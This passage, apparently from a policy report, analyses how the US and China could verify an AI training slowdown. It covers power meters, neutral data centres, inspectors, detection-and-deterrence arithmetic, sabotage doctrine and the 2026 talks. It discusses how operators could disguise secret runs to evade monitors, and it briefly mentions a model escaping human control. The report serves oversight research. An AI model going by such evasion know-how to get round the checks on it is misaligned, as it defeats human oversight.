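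A meter closer to the chips loses some of this advantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that 1,000 power readings a second from a single chip can leak data, even when the chip's Confidential Computing feature is on. It considers the same kind of leak infeasible with totals for many chips. A site meter would still reveal when the operator was busy and roughly how much computing it did. Totals are also weaker evidence than single-chip readings.

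The second remedy allows more detailed checks while keeping the data in the building. In Amodo's version, the two sides agree on a short list of claims that outsiders may check, and the operator withholds its parameters, training data and customer data. On-site recomputation could then test those claims.

The verifier also has secrets to protect. If the operator learned the questions used to test what a model can do, it could train the model to give harmless answers. Confidential Computing might hide the questions, but the machines are in the operator's building, and someone with physical access may be able to defeat that protection. This is the main argument for moving the most sensitive checks somewhere else.

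### One query through a jointly built data centre

The design in *Verification for International AI Governance* uses the operator's data centre and a smaller site in a neutral country.

1. A network device that both sides have inspected records the request and the chatbot's answer. As in recomputation, the operator keeps the text and the verifier receives only hashes.
2. The verifier later picks this exchange at random.
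3. The operator encrypts the request, the answer and the declared model, and sends them to the neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and continue to monitor.
4. Protected machines there decrypt the data and check them against the hashes.
5. The machines run the verifier's tests on the text and the model. Both sides have reviewed the code, although the verifier can keep some of the test material secret. The tests might check that the declared model produced the answer and that the agreement permits this use.
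6. Both sides receive the verdict, and the machines delete the data.

One verdict reveals very little, but many could reveal a lot, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item from a million. A verifier could therefore disguise questions about a developer's methods as compliance tests. The operator would want to examine every test and limit their number, while the verifier would want to keep part of each test secret. Daley argues that designers should measure how much leaks when a verifier asks repeatedly and combines the answers with other intelligence. Researchers have reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley notes that this doesn't show a whole system could resist a hostile state.

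The design also can't by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a large gap now that many models run as agents.

The hardest problem is protecting the neutral site, which would briefly hold some of both sides' most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that construction could start immediately, but says the main security problems have no publicly known solution. Cutting the site off from all networks would make it harder to steal from, but also harder for the two governments to monitor. Each government might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines if it feared a raid. Using several sites in different countries would at least prevent one host from gaining influence by threatening to close its site.

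A neutral site also doesn't conceal where the operator's own chips are. For military chips, the same report suggests small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, then the operator would move it to a secret location, from which its sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. But the sensors could give the location away. If the verifier caused a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, the exact time the sensors registered it would indicate how far away the container was. The report calls the whole idea highly speculative.

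### Inspectors who know too much

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results, and human inspectors could then examine part of the data. Inspectors are a greater risk to the operator than automated tests, because nobody can wipe their memories. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes that they work inside the neutral data centre, see only what the operator agrees to show them, and send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside.

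The inspectors might then have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation for years. The report describes this as unworkable in most situations, but possibly an option for a dispute that would otherwise end the agreement.

Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine secret source code under tight physical controls. A rival state would have a stronger motive to steal what its inspectors saw, so both sides would probably want neutral inspectors. Coe and Vaynman warn that neutral inspectors may not solve the problem. One side may doubt that they would report a violation, and the other may fear that its rival has recruited some of them. The CIA, for example, had people on the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

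## How sure and how fast would detection have to be?

Any agreement will leave some room for cheating because both governments will limit what inspectors can see. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. In one of the report's examples, a flawless verification system covers 80% of a rival's computing hardware. How much the other 20% matters depends on what the rival could gain by using it and how soon the other side could notice and respond.

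### Gains, penalties and the chance of detection

The risk of detection deters a state only if it also expects consequences that outweigh its gains, as Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). A short calculation turns this into a condition. Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects in time, L what it loses if the other side does detect it, and p the chance of detection over the whole violation. The state complies if

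p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G ÷ (G + L)

This condition is similar to Coe and Vaynman's but simpler. For example, if the penalty L is 10 units, p has to exceed 50% to deter a violation that would be worth 10 units if it succeeded, 80% for one worth 40, and 99% for one worth 990. A simulated power meter achieved a detection rate of 87% within a day against its hardest disguise. That rate would deter a state only if the gain were less than about 6.7 times the penalty.

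So p can't stay low if governments think the prize is decisive. They could raise L instead, but the heaviest penalties, such as a military attack, would also endanger the state that imposes them, so a potential cheater may doubt that such penalties would ever be imposed.

The size of G is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never test a disarming first strike in advance and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, G is much smaller than some people at AI companies fear. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that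 wrongly thinks the prize is decisive will be just as hard to deter as one that is right.

The condition also assumes that a state caught cheating keeps none of its gains. If detection comes late and the state keeps a share s of them, the condition becomes

p > G ÷ [(1 − s) × G + L]

With G = 40, L = 10 and s = 0.25, the right side is 100%. Even if detection were certain, the cheater would keep 10 units and lose 10, leaving it no worse off than if it had complied. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the agency's deputy director accordingly described effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary".

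Governments will disagree internally about how much certainty is enough, and an opponent of a slowdown can always ask for more. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification warns that such disagreements often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

### When most alarms are false

A verifier that watches many sites for a rare violation will get mostly false alarms, even with a good detector. Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites and the verifier tests each of them once a day. These numbers are illustrative, but the false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the detection rate of 87% come from Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power meter. The expected number of false alarms is

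200 sites × 365 days × 0.001 = 73 a year

Suppose, again for illustration, that one site-day in 100,000 is a violation. Ten million site-days would then include 100 violations, of which the meter would detect 87. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of all alarms would be real.

The 73 false alarms assume that the verifier restarts the test every day. Kimpson and colleagues' 0.1% chance of a false alarm applies to one continuous watch, however long it lasts, so without restarts the expected number of false alarms across all 200 sites would be at most 0.2. But real alarms would be slower, because each compliant day lowers the running product on which the test relies. If the test had just started, a run that outscored every compliant window would trigger an alarm within ten minutes. After 30 compliant days, it would typically take about 39 hours, and after a year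 about 20 days. A less conspicuous run would take longer.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often states cheat. If one site carried out a secret 90-day run during the year, 90 of the 73,000 site-days would be violations, and on average about half of the alarms would be real. The real alarms would come from the same site day after day, while random false alarms would be scattered across all 200 sites, so the verifier could wait for a second alarm the next day. Two random false alarms in a row at one site should occur only about once in 14 years. But a compliant site may trigger the meter for a lasting reason, such as inference that runs in regular cycles, in which case a second alarm from the same meter would add no evidence of a violation.

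A different kind of check is more informative. If its errors are independent, it changes the odds that an alarm is real as follows:

new odds = old odds × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

An alarm from the power meter multiplies the odds of a violation by 870, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 115. Suppose the verifier adds two more checks, each of which confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms (these rates are also illustrative). The table shows what happens if the verifier acts only when all the checks indicate a violation. The last column is for the case where a tenth of the meter's false alarms have a cause that also makes every later check wrongly confirm them.

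| Checks that agree | Violations caught | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real | Alarms that are real, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 73 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.7 | 44% | 7% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.007 | 99% | 7% |

If the checks share a weakness, a second still helps, but a third adds almost nothing. For example, a power meter and a current probe both measure electricity, so cyclic inference might cause the same error in both. Recomputation relies on the operator's records instead, so it should not have this problem. Requiring all three checks to agree also means missing 30% of violations. It might be better to use the power meter only to decide where to look, and then examine the site more thoroughly.

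Shared weaknesses also make repeated misses more likely. Most of the runs that escaped the meter in the simulation would probably keep escaping it for months, because their rhythm stays the same. If a run instead had a 13% chance of escaping each day, independently of the other days, its chance of escaping for three days would be only 0.2%. Adding a different kind of detector would help, unless the run took place at an undeclared site with no instruments.

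Given these figures, punishment also cannot be automatic. Over a 90-day run, the 200 sites would produce about 18 false alarms. If the two states had 100 sites each and every alarm brought the full penalty, each state would almost certainly incur it whether or not it had cheated. Complying would protect neither state, so the penalty would no longer deter cheating. The penalty has to depend on confirmed violations, and confirming them takes time.

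### Detection in time

The official aim of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in production. To decide how quickly they must detect a diversion, inspectors estimate how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

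| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA value | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | A training run at the compute threshold, or enough chips to complete one |
| Conversion time | 7–10 days from metal, 3–12 months from low-enriched uranium | Length of the training run |
| Protracted diversion | Many small thefts that add up to a significant quantity | Small amounts of hidden computation that add up to a large run |

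A significant quantity depends partly on the designer's skill. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) estimates that an unskilled designer needs about 6 kilograms of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, while an expert needs about 3. The equivalent quantity for AI would change far more, because efficiency is estimated to improve sixfold each year.

Even nuclear safeguards can be too slow. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within a month, but a state might need as little as 7 to 10 days to make weapon components from the metal. That estimate is realistic, since Cochran calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argues that both periods are far too short for diplomatic pressure. Ten days might not even be enough for the agency's staff to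 report to its board and the board to inform the UN Security Council.

For a secret training run, the condition is

detection lag + time to confirm + time to respond < length of the run

As an illustration, suppose it takes 1 day to detect a run, 30 to confirm it and 30 to respond. The response takes effect on day 61, when a 90-day run still has 29 days to go. But if efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the same cluster could reach the same capability in 15 days. The run would end 16 days before the verifier confirmed it.

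The margin would disappear well before the year ended. After about 11 weeks at the sixfold rate, or about four months at a threefold rate, the run would take less than 61 days. An agreement that slowed research on algorithms would give the verifier longer. Disguising the run would also give the verifier a little more time, because the most effective disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation would stretch the 15 days to 29. The operator could instead keep the run at 90 days and use a sixth of the chips. The verifier would then have enough time but would have to find a much smaller run.

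A finished model also doesn't bring its full advantage at once, since the developer still has to test and deploy it. This gives the other side some extra time, though perhaps very little if the model's main use is to speed up AI research.

Negotiators could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which evidence justifies an inspection and by stationing inspectors near the large sites. They could also treat an undeclared cluster as a violation in itself, since its construction would give much longer warning than the training run. That rule would help less if the run took place on declared chips.

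Secrecy makes quick checks harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* distinguishes four successive moments: when an operator does the work, when it commits to a record of that work, when the verifier can check the record, and when a penalty follows. Verifiers generally want short gaps between these moments, but operators may prefer long ones because data are less useful to a rival that sees them months later. A three-month delay to protect secrets would last as long as an entire 90-day run.

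### How much delay a lead allows

If the side that keeps the agreement is well ahead, it can afford to notice a violation later. Suppose it stands still while its rival trains in secret:

remaining lead = original lead − rival's speed × total delay

The lead is the time the rival would need to catch up at its normal pace, defined as a speed of 1. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With an illustrative lead of 180 days and the 61-day delay from above, the United States would still be 119 days ahead when it responded to Chinese cheating. If American companies cheated instead, China would be 241 days behind when it responded, up from 180.

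The same inspections would therefore reassure the United States more than China. The United States could accept fairly slow detection, while China would have reason to demand faster detection. China might also accept some delay if it thought an extra two months made little difference, but that seems unlikely if it believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage.

A lead is a less reliable buffer once AI speeds up AI research. If the secret project advanced at three times the normal pace, it would make 183 days' progress in the 61 days, and the American lead would be gone. The leader may also have misjudged its rival's starting point. And a lead protects a state only from being overtaken. A rival's badly secured model could escape human control or help terrorists even while it was months behind the best.

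### After an alarm

In 1961 Iklé summed up the problem of compliance as "after detection—what?", a question Roberts (2001) returned to in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. Iklé's 1960 study had considered four consequences for a state caught cheating. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might respond politically, and might also take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement or to go beyond it.

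A response to a suspected violation would probably begin with consultation. The verifier would ask what the site was doing, and the operator might settle the matter with a maintenance log or a record of the declared job. With dozens of false alarms a year, most cases would have to end at this stage. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the verifier could inspect the site, but only with standing access or the other government's consent.

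A state that confirms a violation by its rival could suspend its own obligations and start training again. The aim would be to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Suspension doesn't require anyone to stop the secret run, but it works only as fast as the injured state can restart. A government might therefore want its companies to keep a training run ready, which would make the rival nervous. Suspension is also a weak penalty for a state that never valued the slowdown much, because it loses only an agreement it was willing to break.

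Sanctions can make L larger. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty begins enforcement with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. These usually take months or years to hurt, so they are more useful as a threat before a violation than as a way to stop one. If they fail, the draft allows countries to escalate and disrupt the project by other means.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would sabotage any AI project that threatened to let a rival dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival finished its project. States could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres,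 and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that the threat of such attacks would give states leverage to demand inspections.

One objection is that the penalty may be too small. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND observe that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. In the deterrence condition, L would then be little more than wasted money, and p would have to be close to 100%.

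MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers monitor training closely and could restore a version of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. To deter a determined government, the attacker might therefore have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, at a much higher risk of war.

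MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state needs a credible threat of punishment to gain inspection access, but the threat isn't credible unless the state can already detect violations. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, likewise doubts that states could agree on clear red lines or reliably tell who carried out an attack.

False alarms would be particularly dangerous because they could lead to sabotage and then retaliation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. With the illustrative figures above, a state that attacked after every first alarm from a power meter would hit an innocent site more than 99 times out of 100. If it waited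 for confirmation, it might act too late. Each government would also know that its rival faced the same choice, and might attack early for fear of being attacked first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any AI race dangerous, with or without their proposal. In their view, a known series of escalating responses, with talks about red lines, is safer than improvised attacks. They note that deterrence can work without precise red lines. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the limit is. A state that protected its project against sabotage would also have to divert resources from research. They expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would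 leave rivals time to act.

This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection, because a ladder of responses still needs reliable evidence at each step. Sabotage that only delays a project could be somewhat useful under an agreement, since a few weeks' delay would give the other side time to confirm the violation or resume its own training. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

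MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A rival can observe both more easily than automated research, and an alarm at that stage would leave more time for talks. But states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or wait longer for them.

Other researchers propose reducing the pressure to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a combination of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress in AI. The effect of resilience on an agreement would depend on what became more resilient. If a country could withstand attacks by a rival's more capable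 AI, the rival would gain less from cheating. Cutting the illustrative gain, G, from 40 to 10 would lower the required chance of detection from 80% to 50%. But if data centres could withstand sabotage, a state caught cheating would have less to lose, and detection would have to be more certain.

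## How close are the tools and the governments to a verified slowdown?

No government could install a complete system for verifying a slowdown today. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the broadest public estimate of how soon that might change. It assesses how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
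|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

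A slowdown would mean regulating computation in data centres. The researchers think states could verify compliance with such rules "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. States would need to install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and build the jointly inspected site where confidential checks would run.

The estimate is deliberately cautious in some respects. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. But it depends on the jointly inspected site, whose main security problems have no publicly known solution. The "yes" in the table is therefore an expert judgement about what engineers can probably achieve. The five years begin only when governments start working seriously.

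Estimates for single components are shorter, from a few months for a demonstration of Cankaya and colleagues' network gateway to less than two years for one type of flexHEG. But turning a working prototype into equipment that two rival states trust at hundreds of sites would take much more work.

Five years of work on the checks, starting in January 2027, would end in January 2032, which might be after the developments they are meant to control. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR that AI will be doing more than 99% of such research tasks by 2032. AI could speed up the engineering, but probably not the negotiations over access.

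### What would it cost?

The research would be cheap by the industry's standards. IFP puts the price of one advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 averaged more than $100 million a day.

Skilled people are scarcer than money. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. IFP also wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, though verification would be only one of its tasks.

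Deployment would cost more. If the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples consisted of 72-chip racks at $3 million each, the racks would cost about $4.2 billion. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for recomputation would add about $42 million, or 1%. A daily memory wipe would take up 3% of the operator's computing time, equivalent to about $125 million of hardware. Lost computing time could thus cost an operator more than the trusted cluster, although these figures leave out guards, network equipment and any slowdown from restricted links between chips.

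### Who is building the tools?

Baker and colleagues devote a chapter to open problems and analyse what it would take to put the main methods into practice. Their list shows how much research remains:

- securing the whole system, from chips to software;
- certificates from the hardware that describe the work a chip has done;
- network taps and the analysis of their data;
- repeating part of the declared work;
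- checking training data and code;
- accounting for computation with physical sensors, such as power meters;
- checking work unrelated to AI that runs in AI data centres;
- whistleblower programmes;
- reproducing a model's output exactly;
- storing sensitive data until a verifier needs it.

Researchers made progress on several of these in 2026. Cankaya reproduced a small model's output bit for bit, and several groups tested power measurements on real chips. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The system uses DiFR, which compares an operator's output with a trusted model's, token by token.

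Another company, the start-up Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the checks, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The red team matters because the researchers who built the detectors also invented most of the published disguises.

IFP proposes a much larger contest of this kind. Each team would receive a cluster of less than 1 megawatt, run real AI workloads on it and sign mock agreements with the other teams. Organisers would award prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, and for proving that another team had broken one. A cluster of that size holds fewer than about 1,000 H100s, so the contest would test deception realistically, but not at the scale of a frontier run.

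IFP therefore proposes following the contest with a pilot data centre designed for verification, where intelligence agencies would try to defeat the verification by deception. A consortium led by CAISI and industry would coordinate the work, and two government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes. These were proposals in August 2026, when IFP found that no organisation had a mandate to get the technology ready in time.

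Engineers also haven't been told which claims their tools should verify. Some tools can verify only one claim, so Amodo asks companies and governments to decide which ones they most want to check. For example, a device that proves a cluster is doing only inference may be of little use under an agreement that permits training runs up to a certain size.

### What could governments install first?

The maturity of each method suggests an order.

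| When | Measures | Agreement they could support |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Chip registers, sales records, satellites, informants, and inspectors who count chips | A cap on the number of chips, or a halt in which large clusters stay switched off |
| After successful pilots | Site power meters, network taps, memory checks and recomputation of inference | A ban on large training runs at declared sites, with inference allowed |
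| After further research | A jointly inspected data centre, reliable accounting of computing time, and chips that both sides trust | Limits on the size of each run, or on particular kinds of AI research |

States could therefore verify the crudest agreements soonest. IFP thinks a reliable deal today would probably require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that without better technology, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it". Intelligence agencies would also have to do much of the checking.

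Governments could begin some of this work before they agree on anything. The United States could keep better records of where its companies' chips go, and China could do the same for Huawei's. Neither would have to share its records yet, but waiting to start them would make chips sold in the meantime harder to trace.

### The talks of 2026

The current US-China talks on AI go back at least to May 2026, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. He said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead".

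US and Chinese officials met again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their exchanges as candid and constructive. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs.

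The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council issued a nearly identical text on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next meeting is due in November.

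The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said both sides had accepted the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The disagreement is trivial in itself, but a treaty on training runs would have to define much harder terms exactly.

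The agreed text contains no limit on training and no right of inspection. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

An incident channel can't detect a secret training run, because each government decides what to report. It could help after an alarm, when one side needs to ask the other what a data centre is doing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. By mid-November, they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

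On 26 September, within a day of the fact sheet's release, Trump distanced himself from closer cooperation, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

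On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as intended. The accord might improve safety at American companies, but it gives China no way to check them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), which reports the accord, also cites a September poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows that Trump still opposed cooperation in early October.

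Bessent described the dialogue more warmly on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in control of them. In the Oxford report's terms, this is sharing knowledge, which states can already do without inspecting each other's data centres.

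Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China "strategic stability".

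BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance mostly repackages other outlets' news, and its account fits poorly with Trump's public remarks, so the article is weak evidence of a new commitment.

### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

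On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement among many more countries in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

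The principle is close to what Xi asked for in Washington and Shenzhen, so China might find it fairly easy to accept. Trump's opposition to global rules is a more obvious obstacle. Independent checks could be a first step towards verification, but their value would depend on who carries them out and what the inspectors are allowed to see. A general promise of human control is much harder to verify than a limit on computation, because a state could claim to be keeping the promise while training models of any size.

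### The case for preparing now

IFP and the signatories of the July letter want governments to be able to slow AI development, whether or not they ever do. IFP thinks the evidence that AI is taking over AI research is stronger than the evidence about what will follow, so it favours measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small. It thinks that if serious harm occurred before such measures were ready, public pressure could lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

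Verification technology meets that test fairly well, since companies could use it for other purposes. For example, IFP says AI companies could prove to one another that they haven't trained their models on certain dangerous virology data. IFP also suggests that American officials use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress.

MIRI thinks preparation alone would be far from enough. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone, and that a slower race would only postpone the disaster. They want a binding halt, lasting decades if necessary, until people know how to build such systems safely. But both governments would have to give up a technology they regard as a source of power and wealth, and neither has shown any public sign of wanting to.

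### The case against negotiating limits

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) prioritizes keeping the American lead in AI. It argues that if Chinese developers catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company also fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced models for repression and military power. It wants the United States to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models' abilities. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

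Anthropic supports talks with China on safety, but expects them to be most productive when the American lead is large. Bessent made a similar argument in May. Trump also reasoned from the American lead, but concluded that a country with a large lead has no reason to cooperate. A lead can give the United States time to slow down and leverage over China, but it also makes an agreement less attractive to people who expect the lead to last.

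Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Established developers can afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than small competitors, and a speed limit might protect whoever is already ahead.

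The suspicion is reasonable, especially if the leading companies help write the thresholds. It is a weaker objection to research on verification, which by itself restricts nobody. IFP shares part of the concern, since one of its tests for any policy is that it not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

### Would a limit fix China's disadvantage?

Chinese leaders have called for human control of AI and for international cooperation, which could mean anything from exchanging safety methods to signing a treaty. According to the Fudan University analysis, a pause would depend on verification. Neither that position nor Xi's appeals amount to an offer to open Chinese data centres or limit Chinese training runs.

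China has reason to be cautious about a slowdown. Anthropic cites one estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and another that tighter controls could leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With a gap that large, the effects of a slowdown would depend heavily on which limits were chosen.

| Limit | Effect on the two countries | Likely objection |
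|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its present number of chips | The United States keeps 11 times as much computing power | China would accept permanent inferiority |
| Both sides get China's present total | The United States switches off about 91% of its capacity | American companies would lose most of their business |
| Both sides obey the same limit on each run | China can match the largest American run, but the United States can complete many more of them | China would still trail in research and services |
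| Neither side trains a more capable model | The United States keeps its better models | China would have to stop before it caught up |

Applying the same compute limit to every training run looks like the least unequal option, since China's chips could in principle support many runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. A verifier could start counting chips now, but it would need mature technology to enforce a limit on each run.

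Unequal limits can work for a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan accepted the ratio, came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An AI agreement that froze an 11-to-1 ratio could cause similar resentment much sooner, particularly if China's chip production were growing.

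### Export controls help and hinder

American export controls make China's chips easier to count in some ways, because they limit legal imports and give the US government a reason to follow shipments closely. IFP wants the Commerce Department to strengthen the controls and track American chip sales. Those records would also help a verifier draw up a chip balance.

The controls also create some of the gaps in that balance, because smugglers hide their sales and Chinese buyers have more reason to use domestic chips. A register of every large cluster would show American officials which restricted chips had reached China and who owned them. Unless the agreement protected those owners from sanctions, China would be giving American officials evidence to enforce controls it opposes.

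The controls also weaken China's reasons to agree. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls in place. Under that arrangement, China would accept inspections and a limit on its models without gaining access to better chips. It would still benefit from restraint by American companies, but it might not value that enough to agree.

Tighter controls would also extend the American lead, so slow detection would worry Washington less and Beijing more. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the two countries' improved relations. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved afterwards.

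One possible bargain would let China buy more American chips if they go to data centres that inspectors can monitor. The Oxford report rates chip sharing as verifiable today, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control shows why the monitoring would matter. The table keeps two numbers from the earlier example, a gain of 60 units if cheating succeeds and a cost of 1 unit to attempt it, and varies the others for illustration.

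| Bargain | Value of the agreement to China | Chance that secret work succeeds in each period | Chance of detection needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 10 | 10% | 44% |
| Controls stay, and China values the agreement less | 6 | 10% | 81% |
| China receives chips for monitored sites only | 15 | 10% | 26% |
| China receives chips without monitoring | 15 | 20% | 67% |
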